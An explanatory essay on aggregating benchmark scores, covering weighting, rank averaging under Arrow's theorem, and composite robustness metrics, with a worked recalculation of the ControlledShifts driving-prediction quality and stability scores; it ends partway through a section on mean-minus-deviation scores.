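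The same question arises with retention when a model has been tested on several datasets. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on one and from 10% to 5% on another, the average retention is 69%, but the retention of average accuracy is 85%. The first figure gives the datasets equal weight, and the second weights them by clean accuracy.

### Categories and overlapping metrics

The way a designer divides shifts into tests also determines how much each shift counts in the average. Suppose one model scores 60% under noise and 80% under blur, while another scores 70% and 66%. The first leads on average, 70% to 68%. If the designer replaces the noise test with three similar ones, and each model gets its original noise score on all three, the averages become 65% and 69%, and the second model leads.

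Averaging within each category first, then across categories, prevents this. But the designer still has to choose the categories. Becker and colleagues classify image degradations both by cause and by visible effect. Blur from a lens and blur from a camera's image processing have the same effect but different causes, so they share one category under the first scheme below and occupy two under the second:

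- By effect, the two kinds of blur split the weight of a single category.
- By cause, each belongs to a different stage of the imaging process and shares that stage's weight with other faults.

Their benchmark combines 59 degradations from three collections of 19, 24 and 16. Weighting all 59 equally would give the largest collection 41% of the weight and the smallest 27%, which reflects only how many degradations each group of researchers implemented.

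Groups of metrics raise the same issue. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of language models that use software tools for financial tasks, has nine metrics. A program calculates three of them and a language model judges the other six, so a flat average gives the judged metrics two thirds of the weight. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.788 on the flat average and 0.826 when the two groups count equally. In this case, only the eighth and ninth of the 13 models swap places in the ranking.

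Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, either. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the energy that models use on seven sets of tasks. In a plain sum, one coding test accounts for 27–36% of the variation between models and hardware settings, while an instruction-following test accounts for 3–7%. With a geometric mean, each component accounts for 9–20%, although the rankings are almost the same.

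When metrics measure nearly the same thing, averaging them counts it more than once. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of tests for AI agents, a single statistical component explains 67.1% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A plain average therefore gives a lot of weight to what the benchmarks share. The component explains only 32.0% of the variation in results on individual tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* attributes the lower figure to abilities that benchmark averages hide, but some of the difference may come from random variation, which is larger on single tasks.

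### Averaging ranks

Averaging ranks instead of raw scores avoids the problem of incompatible units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of image models, ranks the models on each metric. It averages the ranks within each task and then across tasks, so a task with three metrics has the same weight as a task with one.

A common version is the mean win rate, the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. It puts models in the same order as averaging their ranks. Shchur and colleagues point out the drawbacks that it ignores the size of each win and changes when new models join the benchmark.

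Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Here the models are X, Y and Z, and W joins later:

| Number of tasks | Order with three models | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first, X and Y each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and Z wins 7. Then W is added, which loses to Y on every task but beats X on three. Y now has 19 wins out of 27 and X has 16, so Y moves ahead of X even though the original three models are still in the same order on every task.

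Adding a third model can also reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and output length on exam questions in 57 subjects. On world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from two places above GPT-3.5 to one place below it. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

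One could instead compare models two at a time and pick the one that does better on more metrics. The result for a pair then doesn't depend on any other model, but the results may not form a ranking. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length, so each model lost to one of the others and none won overall.

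The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no method of combining ranks into a consistent overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- No single task always determines the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
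- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, which depend on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Adding a model can't change another model's average accuracy. But averaging requires knowing how many points on one task are worth a point on another, which is the problem ranks were supposed to avoid.

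Zhang and Hardt also tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. For the first group, they simulated replacing some of each task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on the task, so it works like giving the task less weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the combination of changes that disturbed the final ranking most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where model rankings often differed between tasks, 54% of model pairs swapped order, compared with 11% on GLUE, a language benchmark where rankings were mostly similar across tasks.

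Across the benchmarks in this group, disagreement between tasks correlated at 0.96 with this sensitivity, as expected, since weights matter only if tasks disagree. However, the sensitivity figures are worst cases, and some of the changes left as few as 1% of a task's labels intact. For win rates, Zhang and Hardt tested whether adding weaker models could reorder the top fifth of the ranking. In more than half of the eleven benchmarks, at least one of these top models could move by at least half the length of the top fifth.

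Arrow's theorem is less discouraging if the fourth condition is unnecessary. Real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns that guarantee a consistent result. In one pattern, the models can be arranged on a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of metrics, pairwise voting then meets the other three conditions.

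Gordienko and colleagues found at least one contradictory set of votes in 51 of the 57 subjects, but across all the combinations of models and metrics they tried, 93.65% of the votes gave a consistent ranking. Consistent rankings were most common when the metrics overlapped. Three versions of accuracy always produced one, while one accuracy metric combined with speed and length did so 80.84% of the time. A consistent ranking may therefore mean only that the metrics measure the same quality.

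### When an average represents its parts

An average lets a large gain in one place make up for losses elsewhere. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to target in training to reach first place. The developer adds up the largest available gains until they equal the model's average deficit multiplied by the number of tasks. A model that trails by an average of one point over 20 tasks needs 20 points in total, which could all come from one task.

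Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked on ten leaderboards whether the model with the better average also won on most tasks, led by a meaningful margin and kept its lead without a few of the datasets. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, that model failed at least one of these checks.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony, which is meant to show whether a benchmark's average represents its parts. They divide the questions into groups on which a model behaves similarly, then calculate:

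1. Let wᵢ be the share of questions in group i, aᵢ the model's accuracy on that group and μ its overall accuracy.
2. Give each group a closeness score Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), where b depends on the typical spread of the accuracies and is at least 0.02.
3. Multiply wᵢ by Kᵢ and rescale the products so that they add up to 1. Call the results pᵢ.
4. With k groups, Harmony is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k.

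Harmony runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the pᵢ are nearly equal, and low when a few groups contain most of the questions or when some groups' accuracies are unusually far from the average.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others and measured accuracy again. Accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ, a high-Harmony set of reading questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a low-Harmony set of medical research questions. This supports treating low Harmony as a warning sign, although they removed a larger share of questions from low-Harmony benchmarks, which would tend to change accuracy more anyway.

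The formula can give odd results. Suppose a benchmark has four groups of equal size, and a model's accuracies are 90%, 90%, 50% and 50%. Every group is 20 points from the average of 70%, so all four closeness scores are equal and Harmony is 1, the highest possible score. If the accuracies are 70%, 70%, 70% and 76%, Harmony is only 0.81, even though every group is much closer to the average. Unequal group sizes also lower Harmony. If one group holds 85% of the questions and three hold 5% each, Harmony is 0.42 even when accuracy is identical in all four.

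Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend Harmony to complement the results for each group, and these cases are a good reason to publish both. The same calculation would work on a robustness table with shifts as the groups, since it needs only each shift's weight and the model's accuracy under it. But a model that scores 90% under half the shifts and 50% under the other half could get a perfect Harmony score too.

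## A worked case: quality and stability scores for driving prediction

ControlledShifts, the driving benchmark that Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues released in August 2026, gives every model a quality score and a stability score, using the same formula with a different reference for each. The published results are detailed enough for readers to recalculate the scores and trace them back to metres and collisions.

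The models are trajectory predictors, which use the recent movements of road users, and usually a map, to predict where those road users will be over the next few seconds. ControlledShifts uses about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 9.1-second traffic recordings. Four of the five models it compares, AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR, are well-known predictors built on transformers (networks that learn which parts of their input are relevant to each other). The fifth is a small "naive" network whose only input is the past track of the ego-agent, the car that made the recording.

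Each model proposes six possible paths, and ControlledShifts measures five kinds of error:

- MinFDE is the distance in metres between the true final position and the nearest of the six predicted ones.
- MinADE is the distance between the true path and the nearest predicted path, averaged over all time steps.
- BrierFDE is MinFDE plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to that path.
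- The miss rate is the share of scenarios in which none of the six paths comes close enough to the true one.
- The collision rate is the share in which a predicted path comes within a set distance of another road user's recorded path.

### Three ways to hold out unusual scenes

Each benchmark in ControlledShifts ranks or groups the scenarios by one property and withholds the unusual ones. SEEN results come from validation scenarios that resemble the training data, and UNSEEN results from the withheld scenarios. A control setting called UNIFORM splits the scenarios at random, so its two sets should be equally hard, and their average errors differ by about 1% or less.

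The BackgroundAgents benchmark withholds scenes crowded with road users that don't affect the ego-agent. Its labels come from *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), in which five people marked every road user in each recording that might influence the car's driving. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, but on average only 13% of road users were marked. The rest are background agents, such as parked cars and people on the pavement. The withheld scenes, labelled UNSEEN, have many more background agents than the other scenes but about the same number of relevant road users.

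EgoSafeShift withholds the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the underlying method, and *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that can centre it on the ego-agent. The toolkit measures how each road user moves (speed, acceleration, waiting time) and how close each pair comes to a conflict. One pair measure is the braking needed to avoid a crash, Δv²/2d, where Δv is the difference in speed and d is the gap. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s on one 25 metres ahead needs to brake at 2 m/s². To score a scene, the toolkit caps each measure, takes a weighted sum, gives more weight to road users near the ego-agent and divides by the number of road users scored.

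A scene can look safe only because somebody braked in time, so Stoler and colleagues also calculated each road user's score as if it had continued along its lane at constant speed. They kept the higher of the two scores.

Environments, the third benchmark, splits the data by road layout. It converts each map into a graph, groups the graphs into ten clusters by shape, and withholds the most distinct clusters as the UNSEEN set. These are the simpler layouts, mostly long parallel roads where cars go straight, so the UNSEEN roads are unfamiliar but not obviously harder.

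ControlledShifts checks that the benchmarks test different things by counting the scenarios they share. For most pairs of test sets, the shared scenarios make up 8–9% of all the scenarios in the two sets combined. That overlap is low, but two random test sets with 15% of the scenarios each would overlap just as little. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift overlap by only 1%, possibly because dividing a scene's safety score by the number of road users gives a low score to a street full of parked cars.

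### One formula with two references

For each metric, the calculation takes a reference error R and the model's error M on both sets:

gain = √( (R_seen / M_seen) × (R_unseen / M_unseen) )

A gain of 2 means that the model has half the reference's error. Higher is better because the reference's error is the numerator, whereas it is the denominator in the mean corruption error and in the scaled errors of *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. The benchmark score is the arithmetic mean of the five gains, and the overall score is the arithmetic mean of the three benchmark scores.

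For the quality score, R is the naive model's error on the same SEEN and UNSEEN sets. For the stability score, R is the error of the same model design on the two UNIFORM sets. The naive model therefore always has a quality of 1, and every model has a stability of 1 in the UNIFORM setting.

ControlledShifts trains each design separately for each benchmark because each benchmark has its own training set. The stability score therefore compares two different networks with the same design, so it reflects both the distribution shift and differences between their training runs.

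The designers wanted two scores because either can mislead on its own. In their example, AutoBot's errors grow by a larger percentage under shift than those of the other models. Someone who looked only at this growth would reject AutoBot, even though its predicted paths have the lowest collision rate of all five models.

### Wayformer's quality score, step by step

Wayformer has the highest quality score on EgoSafeShift, 3.26. The gains below are calculated from the published errors:

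| Metric | Naive error, SEEN and UNSEEN | Wayformer error, SEEN and UNSEEN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrierFDE | 11.480, 11.810 | 2.592, 2.847 | 4.29 |
| MinFDE | 10.961, 11.294 | 2.113, 2.356 | 4.99 |
| MinADE | 3.672, 3.965 | 0.828, 0.904 | 4.41 |
| Miss rate | 0.643, 0.687 | 0.374, 0.378 | 1.77 |
| Collision rate | 0.049, 0.053 | 0.052, 0.066 | 0.87 |
| Mean | | | 3.26 |

The naive model's MinFDE is 5.19 times Wayformer's on the SEEN set and 4.79 times on the UNSEEN set, with a geometric mean of 4.99.

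The last gain is below 1 because Wayformer's paths collide more often than the naive model's on both sets. Readers can't tell this from the score of 3.26. The three distance metrics supply 84% of the total, both because they are three of the five metrics and because their gains are so large. If Wayformer's collision rate doubled, its score would fall only from 3.26 to 3.18, and an 8% cut in MinFDE would offset the drop.

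A geometric mean of the five metrics would give 2.71 instead, because doubling any one error changes the mean by the same factor. The models would keep the same order on the overall quality score, but Wayformer's lead over AutoBot would shrink from 0.51 to 0.23.

BrierFDE also adds little to MinFDE. For AutoBot, the two differ by 0.69 in every setting, which is the penalty when a model gives each of its six paths a probability of one sixth. AutoBot's probabilities apparently contained no information about which path was best, so for this model the benchmark counts almost the same measurement twice.

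SceneTransformer and MTR also have higher collision rates than the naive model on every benchmark. The designers conclude that the accuracy of these large models mostly reflects the geometry of the path and does not carry over to safety. That seems right by this metric, but the naive model's low collision rate is a strange standard of safety, because its best guess is typically 11 metres off at the end of the path, and a path that leaves the road may not come near anyone.

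### Two nearly opposite rankings

Each cell of this table gives the quality score followed by the stability score. The averages are calculated from the published benchmark scores.

| Model | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.10, 0.92 | 3.26, 1.03 | 2.02, 0.89 | 2.80, 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.46, 0.82 | 2.29, 0.79 | 2.10, 0.92 | 2.28, 0.84 |
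| MTR | 2.51, 0.99 | 2.36, 0.97 | 1.84, 1.01 | 2.24, 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.85, 0.92 | 1.98, 1.02 | 1.46, 0.98 | 1.76, 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.19 | 1.00, 1.03 |

Wayformer and AutoBot rank first and second on quality but fourth and fifth on stability, while the naive model ranks last on quality and first on stability. The rank correlation between the two averages is −0.8. The designers point out that the formula doesn't require this result, since one model could lead on both, and they take it as a sign that the two references capture complementary aspects of robustness.

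These results are not good evidence that better predictors are less stable, although the quality and stability scores do measure different things. With only five models, a random stability order would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower in 8 of the 120 possible orders. The negative correlation also depends on a single benchmark, Environments. Without it, the stability order becomes MTR, Wayformer, SceneTransformer, naive, AutoBot, and the correlation with quality becomes +0.6. Leaving out either of the other two benchmarks instead gives −0.8 or −0.9.

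AutoBot ranks second on quality, ahead of MTR by 2.28 to 2.24, because of its low collision rate. On the other four metrics alone, MTR would lead by 2.58 to 2.34. AutoBot has a lower MinFDE than MTR on all three benchmarks but about twice the MinADE, so its paths end near the right place but follow a poor route. Which model predicts better depends on how the car's planning software uses the paths.

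### How stability can rise when errors grow

On EgoSafeShift, all five of Wayformer's errors are larger on the UNSEEN set than on the SEEN set. MinFDE rises by 11% and the collision rate by 27%. Yet its stability is 1.03, which looks like a slight improvement under shift.

The formula allows this because it multiplies the SEEN and UNSEEN errors together, so a low error on familiar scenes can offset a high one on unfamiliar scenes. A model with errors of 2 metres on SEEN scenes and 8 metres on UNSEEN scenes has the same product as one with 4 metres on both. If their UNIFORM errors are equal, the two models have the same stability, even though the first model's error quadruples under shift and the second's doesn't change.

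This happened with Wayformer, whose UNIFORM errors on EgoSafeShift are on average 1.08 times its SEEN errors and 0.99 times its UNSEEN errors. The combined score is 1.03, whereas the UNSEEN result alone would have given 0.99, a very slight loss.

The good SEEN result is probably due to easier scenes, since EgoSafeShift moved the hardest ones out of the SEEN set. MTR and SceneTransformer also did better on this set than on the UNIFORM validation set. But AutoBot and the naive model did worse, so easier scenes don't fully explain the results. Having fewer difficult examples to learn from may have hurt those two models, or their training runs may just have been less successful.

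Dividing by the SEEN result, as retention does, would not solve the problem, because an easy SEEN set would make the model look fragile. Wayformer's final error on the UNSEEN scenes is 11% above its SEEN error but only 1% above its error on the UNIFORM test set, so the size of the apparent loss depends largely on the choice of reference.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, found a larger version of this. They had previously trained predictors on Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, and tested them on Waymo data. This time they did the reverse. They measured robustness by how much each model's error increased from the dataset it was trained on to the other one. EP-Q is a small model that describes paths with polynomials. The average error of its top prediction rose by 78% when it was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, but fell by 2%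 in the other direction. This surprised them because the Waymo training set was more than twice as large.

One of their explanations is that they had made the Waymo task easier. To match the two datasets, they gave the models five seconds of past movement instead of Waymo's usual 1.1, so the models may have been shown many of the difficult manoeuvres instead of having to predict them. They also suggest that Waymo's cleaner recordings prepared the models badly for noisier ones.

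The published errors also allow a comparison with the test set held fixed. On Argoverse 2, the EP-Q trained on Waymo has an error of 1.46 metres, 26% more than the 1.16 metres of the EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 itself. On Waymo, the EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 has an error of 1.14 metres, 39% more than the 0.82 metres of the one trained on Waymo. By this measure, training on Waymo, the larger dataset, generalised better, at least for this model and metric. Most of the contrast between 78% and −2% came from the difference in difficulty between the two test sets.

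Koh and colleagues recommended the same kind of comparison for WILDS. ControlledShifts could adopt it by testing its UNIFORM networks on the UNSEEN scenes they were not trained on. The UNIFORM and UNSEEN results now come from mostly different scenes.

### Scenes that lower the errors by themselves

The naive model ranks first on stability entirely because of Environments, where it scores 1.19, compared with 0.95 on the other two benchmarks. A model without a map should benefit when the test roads are mostly straight, and its final error is 28% lower on the UNSEEN roads than on the UNIFORM test set.

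But its final error is also 24% lower on the SEEN roads, which include the turns and busy junctions, so an easier test set can't explain that drop. None of the four other models improved by more than about 9% there, and Wayformer's error rose by 18%. The naive model also missed the true path more often on both sets than in the UNIFORM setting, so it seems to have made fewer very large errors and more moderate ones. This could be due to the different training scenes or just to the training run.

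Whatever the cause, the naive model's improvement lowers everyone else's quality score. For a single metric, the two scores are linked exactly:

quality under shift = quality in the UNIFORM setting × (model's stability / naive model's stability)

Wayformer's gain on MinFDE drops from 4.59 in the UNIFORM setting to 2.78 on Environments. Its own stability on that metric is 0.82, which alone would lower the gain to 3.76. The rest of the drop comes from dividing by the naive model's stability, which is 1.35. A reader who saw only the quality scores would probably attribute the whole drop to Wayformer.

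Collision rates cause a similar difficulty on BackgroundAgents. MTR's three distance errors and its miss rate rise by 21–26% from SEEN to UNSEEN scenes, but its collision rate falls by 39%. Its stability gains on the first four metrics average 0.93, but the gain of 1.23 on collisions raises the score to 0.99, almost perfect stability. SceneTransformer and Wayformer show the same pattern. Collision rates probably fall because the crowded scenes leave more room around the paths that matter. The models are unlikely to have become better at avoiding collisions while their predictions became less accurate.

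Stoler and colleagues also calculated the collision rate of the paths that people really took, which helps check for this kind of effect. When they held out the 20% of scenes with the highest safety scores, the rate for the recorded paths rose from 0.005 to 0.017, and MTR's rose from 0.044 to 0.100. When they held out clusters of scenes by road layout and other features, the recorded paths' rate fell by 22% and MTR's by 15%. Part of any change in a model's collision rate therefore comes from the scenes, but not all of it, since MTR's excess over the recorded paths still more than doubled in the scenes with high safety scores, from 0.039 to 0.083. ControlledShifts would be easier to interpret if it listed results for the recorded paths alongside its five models.

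The naive model offers a partial substitute on BackgroundAgents. It takes no input about other road users, so their presence can't directly affect its predictions. Its final error is still 12% higher on the UNSEEN scenes than on the SEEN ones, compared with 21–27% for the other models. The crowded scenes must differ in some other way that makes the ego-agent's path harder to predict, and this may account for around half of the increase in error that appears to come from background agents.

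Roelofs and colleagues kept the scenes fixed and deleted the background agents from them. Wayformer's average MinADE rose only from 0.393 to 0.406 metres, or 3%. On BackgroundAgents it rises by 23%, although deleting road users is a different change from adding them. The error went up in some scenes and down in others, and the average size of the change was 0.10 metres. Wayformer's predictions do respond to road users that should not affect them, but on the same scenes this reduces overall accuracy only slightly.

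### Does the stability order survive?

The stability ranking depends less on the formula than these problems suggest. The table shows the averages over the three benchmarks as published, then recalculated from the UNSEEN sets alone, and then recalculated again without the collision rate.

| Model | Published method | UNSEEN only | UNSEEN only, no collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
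| MTR | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Wayformer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| AutoBot | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, although the published method makes every model look more stable than it is on the UNSEEN scenes. AutoBot's last place is the best-supported result, because it trails by a wide margin in every column. The naive model's first place still depends on Environments, and the three models in the middle are close together.

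ControlledShifts reports a single training run for each model on each benchmark, so its table doesn't show how much these averages would change with retraining. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained each of four predictors nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2. Wayformer's results varied little from run to run, but AutoBot's varied widely on every metric. *STEP* warns that a single run can give a false impression of which model is better. AutoBot's low stability in ControlledShifts could therefore be partly the result of an unlucky training run.

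Another of their experiments does support the same conclusion, though. They tested the predictors on German roundabouts after training them either on those roundabouts or only on Argoverse 2, which comes mostly from the United States. AutoBot's MinADE was 3.0 times as high when it was trained on Argoverse 2 as when it was trained on the roundabouts, and Wayformer's was 2.4 times as high. The test scenes were the same in both cases, so differences in their difficulty can't explain the increases.

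### The choice of a naive network

ControlledShifts names the choice of reference as the main weakness of its score. The paper considers a constant-speed rule, which anyone can reproduce and understand, but argues that the rule's errors would be so large that differences between real models would be hard to see. (A larger reference error raises every model's gain on a metric by the same factor and leaves the ratios between models unchanged, so this objection is mainly about how the scores look.) The small trained network it uses instead is a closer competitor, but it is less clear what beating it means. The paper also acknowledges that its three kinds of shift leave out others a car will meet, such as a new city or a different mix of road users, and that it has tried the method only on driving data.

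A constant-speed rule would have another advantage that the designers do not mention: it needs no training, so its errors could change only when the scenes changed. The naive network's MinADE is 32% higher on the SEEN scenes of BackgroundAgents than on those of the UNIFORM setting, while the other four models' errors differ by at most 5%. Because the naive network's error is the numerator of the gain, this increase raises every other model's gain on MinADE. Wayformer's gain rises from 4.15 in the UNIFORM setting to 4.87 on BackgroundAgents, even though its own MinADE is higher on both sets.

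## Merging quality and stability into one number

Navarro and colleagues report quality and stability separately. Other designers merge the two, and a simple identity limits what a merger can achieve. With C as clean accuracy and S as shifted accuracy:

clean accuracy × retention = C × (S / C) = S

Multiplying quality by stability gives shifted accuracy, which the experimenter has already measured. Anyone who designs a different composite score has to explain what it adds to shifted accuracy. In several published scores, the addition is a penalty for doing well on clean data.

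### Products, averages and penalties

A designer who cares more about stability than about quality might give retention a larger exponent:

score = C^a × (S / C)^b = S^b × C^(a − b)

If b is larger than a, the exponent of C is negative, so raising clean accuracy while shifted accuracy stays the same lowers the score. With a = 1 and b = 2, the score is S²/C, and a model with an accuracy of 0.70 on both tests scores 0.70. If its clean accuracy rises to 0.80 and its shifted accuracy stays at 0.70, its score falls to 0.61, even though the change is a Pareto improvement. This can't happen if a is larger than b, but then the score is just a weighted product of clean and shifted accuracy, so calculating retention is unnecessary.

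Averages of clean accuracy and retention have similar trouble. All three models in this table have a shifted accuracy of 0.70:

| Clean accuracy | Retention | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.8500 | 0.837 | 0.824 |
| 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.8375 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.8500 | 0.837 | 0.824 |

Suppose stability is shifted accuracy S divided by clean accuracy, and S is fixed at 0.70. The arithmetic mean of clean accuracy and stability falls as clean accuracy rises from 0.70 to √0.70, or about 0.84, and then rises again. A model that is perfect on clean data only ties with one that gets 30% of clean inputs wrong. The harmonic mean rises until clean accuracy reaches about 0.84 and then falls, so it penalises further improvement. The geometric mean is √S whatever the clean accuracy, so it ranks models exactly as shifted accuracy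 does.

Subtracting the drop from shifted accuracy, as in the composite for models A and B at the start, fails for every positive weight, because a higher clean accuracy always makes the drop larger. Subtracting it from clean accuracy is safer:

C − w × (C − S) = (1 − w) × C + w × S

For any w between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of clean and shifted accuracy, so raising either accuracy without lowering the other cannot lower it.

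A large drop in accuracy may predict poor results under stronger shifts, as with model B. But a designer who penalises the drop for that reason should show that the drop predicts those results better than shifted accuracy does.

### The CHAOS score for chart reading

Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models that answer questions about charts in *CHAOS*. They altered the charts in ten ways, such as blurring or fading them, and the questions in five, such as adding typos. They chose three severity levels with the help of an online study of 42 people. At the hardest level for each visual change, at least one person could still answer correctly.

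They objected that earlier scores treat equal drops as equivalent even when the models started from very different clean accuracies. Their own score averages this quantity over the levels:

1 − (1 − S) / ((S / C)² + 1 / C)

According to the paper, the score is 1 when accuracy doesn't degrade and 0 when the model fails completely at every level. The formula gives different results:

- A model that stays at 0.6 under every change scores 1 − 0.4/(1 + 1.667), or 0.85.
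- A model that falls from 0.1 to 0 scores 1 − 1/(0 + 10), or 0.90.

A model that fails completely under shift scores 1 − C, so it scores higher if it performed worse before the shift.

Real chart models rarely drop to zero accuracy. When Moured and colleagues gave four of them black images, the models still got 8–18% of the questions right through guesswork and general knowledge. A model that ignored the charts could therefore realistically be right 10% of the time on every test. It would score 0.92, higher than the 0.85 of Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the 13 real models.

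The formula gives sensible results on more ordinary inputs. For a given clean accuracy, the score always rises with shifted accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean charts and at every level of both kinds of change, and it has the highest score. The formula also reproduces the published scores, so a misprint doesn't explain the strange results at the extremes.

One pair of models in the published results does fail the Pareto test, however:

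| Model | Clean | Altered charts (easy, middle, hard) | Altered questions (easy, middle, hard) | Score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyChart | 83.6% | 77.9%, 57.5%, 28.5% | 71.4%, 60.1%, 52.3% | 73.5 |
| UReader | 59.3% | 52.9%, 42.2%, 26.3% | 54.3%, 49.5%, 46.9% | 75.5 |

TinyChart is more accurate than UReader in all seven conditions but has the lower score. Both terms in the formula's denominator shrink as clean accuracy C grows, so the score always falls if shifted accuracy stays the same. On the hardest charts, TinyChart scores 0.45 with 28.5% accuracy, while UReader scores 0.61 with 26.3%.

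This is the only such reversal among the 13 models, and it doesn't undermine the paper's broader finding that general-purpose models are more robust than chart specialists (80.7 against 68.7 on average). The two groups have nearly the same average clean accuracy, 77.4% and 78.0%, so the formula's dependence on C can't explain much of the gap in robustness.

### Scores that leave accuracy out

Some composites contain no term for how good the model is. AURORA is an open-source tool that tests models on tabular data, such as records of network connections, by altering the records to cause mistakes. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, define its score as:

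robustness score = 100 − (targeted success + changed predictions + accuracy loss) / 3

All three terms are percentages. Targeted success is the share of attacked records that the attacker pushes into a chosen class, changed predictions is the share whose predicted class changes at all, and accuracy loss is 100 minus retention. AURORA discounts the first two when the altered records are unrealistic, for example when a connection uses several protocols at once.

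Silva and colleagues tried AURORA on a model that detects network intrusions and correctly classified 99.3% of 1,000 unaltered records. For the most effective realistic attacks, the three terms were 84.5, 89.2 and 88.6, which gives a score of 13. The score was 65 when they averaged over all the realistic attack methods, including one that never succeeded. The second and third terms are nearly equal because, when a model is almost always right, almost any change to a prediction is a new mistake. Two thirds of such a model's score therefore comes from practically one measurement.

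Attacks designed for images produced impossible records and reduced accuracy to as little as 18.8%, but even for the most effective of them the score was 73. The score stayed high because the discount had cut the first two terms to nearly zero, and accuracy loss alone can't bring it below 67. Silva and colleagues warn that unsuitable attacks can make a model look robust in this way.

A model that labels every connection harmless would score 100 by the formula, because its answers never change, although it would label only a quarter of these records correctly.

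Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, average three components in their Composite Reliability Score for language models:

- Calibration is 1 − (model's calibration error / largest calibration error among the models tested). Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy.
- Robustness is retention when the questions contain typos, paraphrases or misleading synonyms.
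- Uncertainty is (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5. Here AUROC is the probability that the model is less certain of a randomly chosen wrong answer than of a randomly chosen right one.

A model that is right 20% of the time, with or without typos in the input, could score close to 1 if its confidence is high on the correct answers and low on the rest. Some users would be happy with that, since they could discard the low-confidence answers, but they would still want to know that the model's accuracy is only 20%.

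Dividing by the largest calibration error also makes every score depend on the worst-calibrated model in the group. Suppose model P has a calibration error of 0.03, a robustness of 0.70 and an uncertainty score of 0.60, while model Q has 0.04, 0.78 and 0.65. If the largest calibration error in the group is 0.06, P leads by 0.600 to 0.588. If another model with an error of 0.12 joins the group, Q leads by 0.699 to 0.683.

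When Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights, the top three and bottom three of their ten models kept their order. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models with good calibration mostly had good retention and uncertainty scores too.

More seriously, some of the published totals don't follow from the components. Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-7B and Falcon-7B should score 0.58, 0.38 and 0.31, but the table lists 0.63, 0.57 and 0.52. The published totals keep the same ranking but shrink the gap between the best and worst models from 0.50 to 0.29. The table also gives the top model, Mistral-8x22B, a calibration component of 0.91, which is too high. Its calibration error is half the largest one, so the component should be 0.50, or 0.60 after the best recalibration.

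The index in BRUCE, the benchmark of degraded science pictures, also consists mostly of changes from a model's own results on clean pictures. Its calibration component is the absolute difference between calibration error on degraded and clean pictures, so it penalizes an improvement in calibration as much as an equal decline. If a model's confidence is unavailable, Rehman and Shafique leave this component out and rescale the rest, so two models' index values may not measure the same things.

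### Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

Investors have long weighed the average return of a portfolio against its variability, and some designers do the same with test results:

score = mean − k × standard deviation

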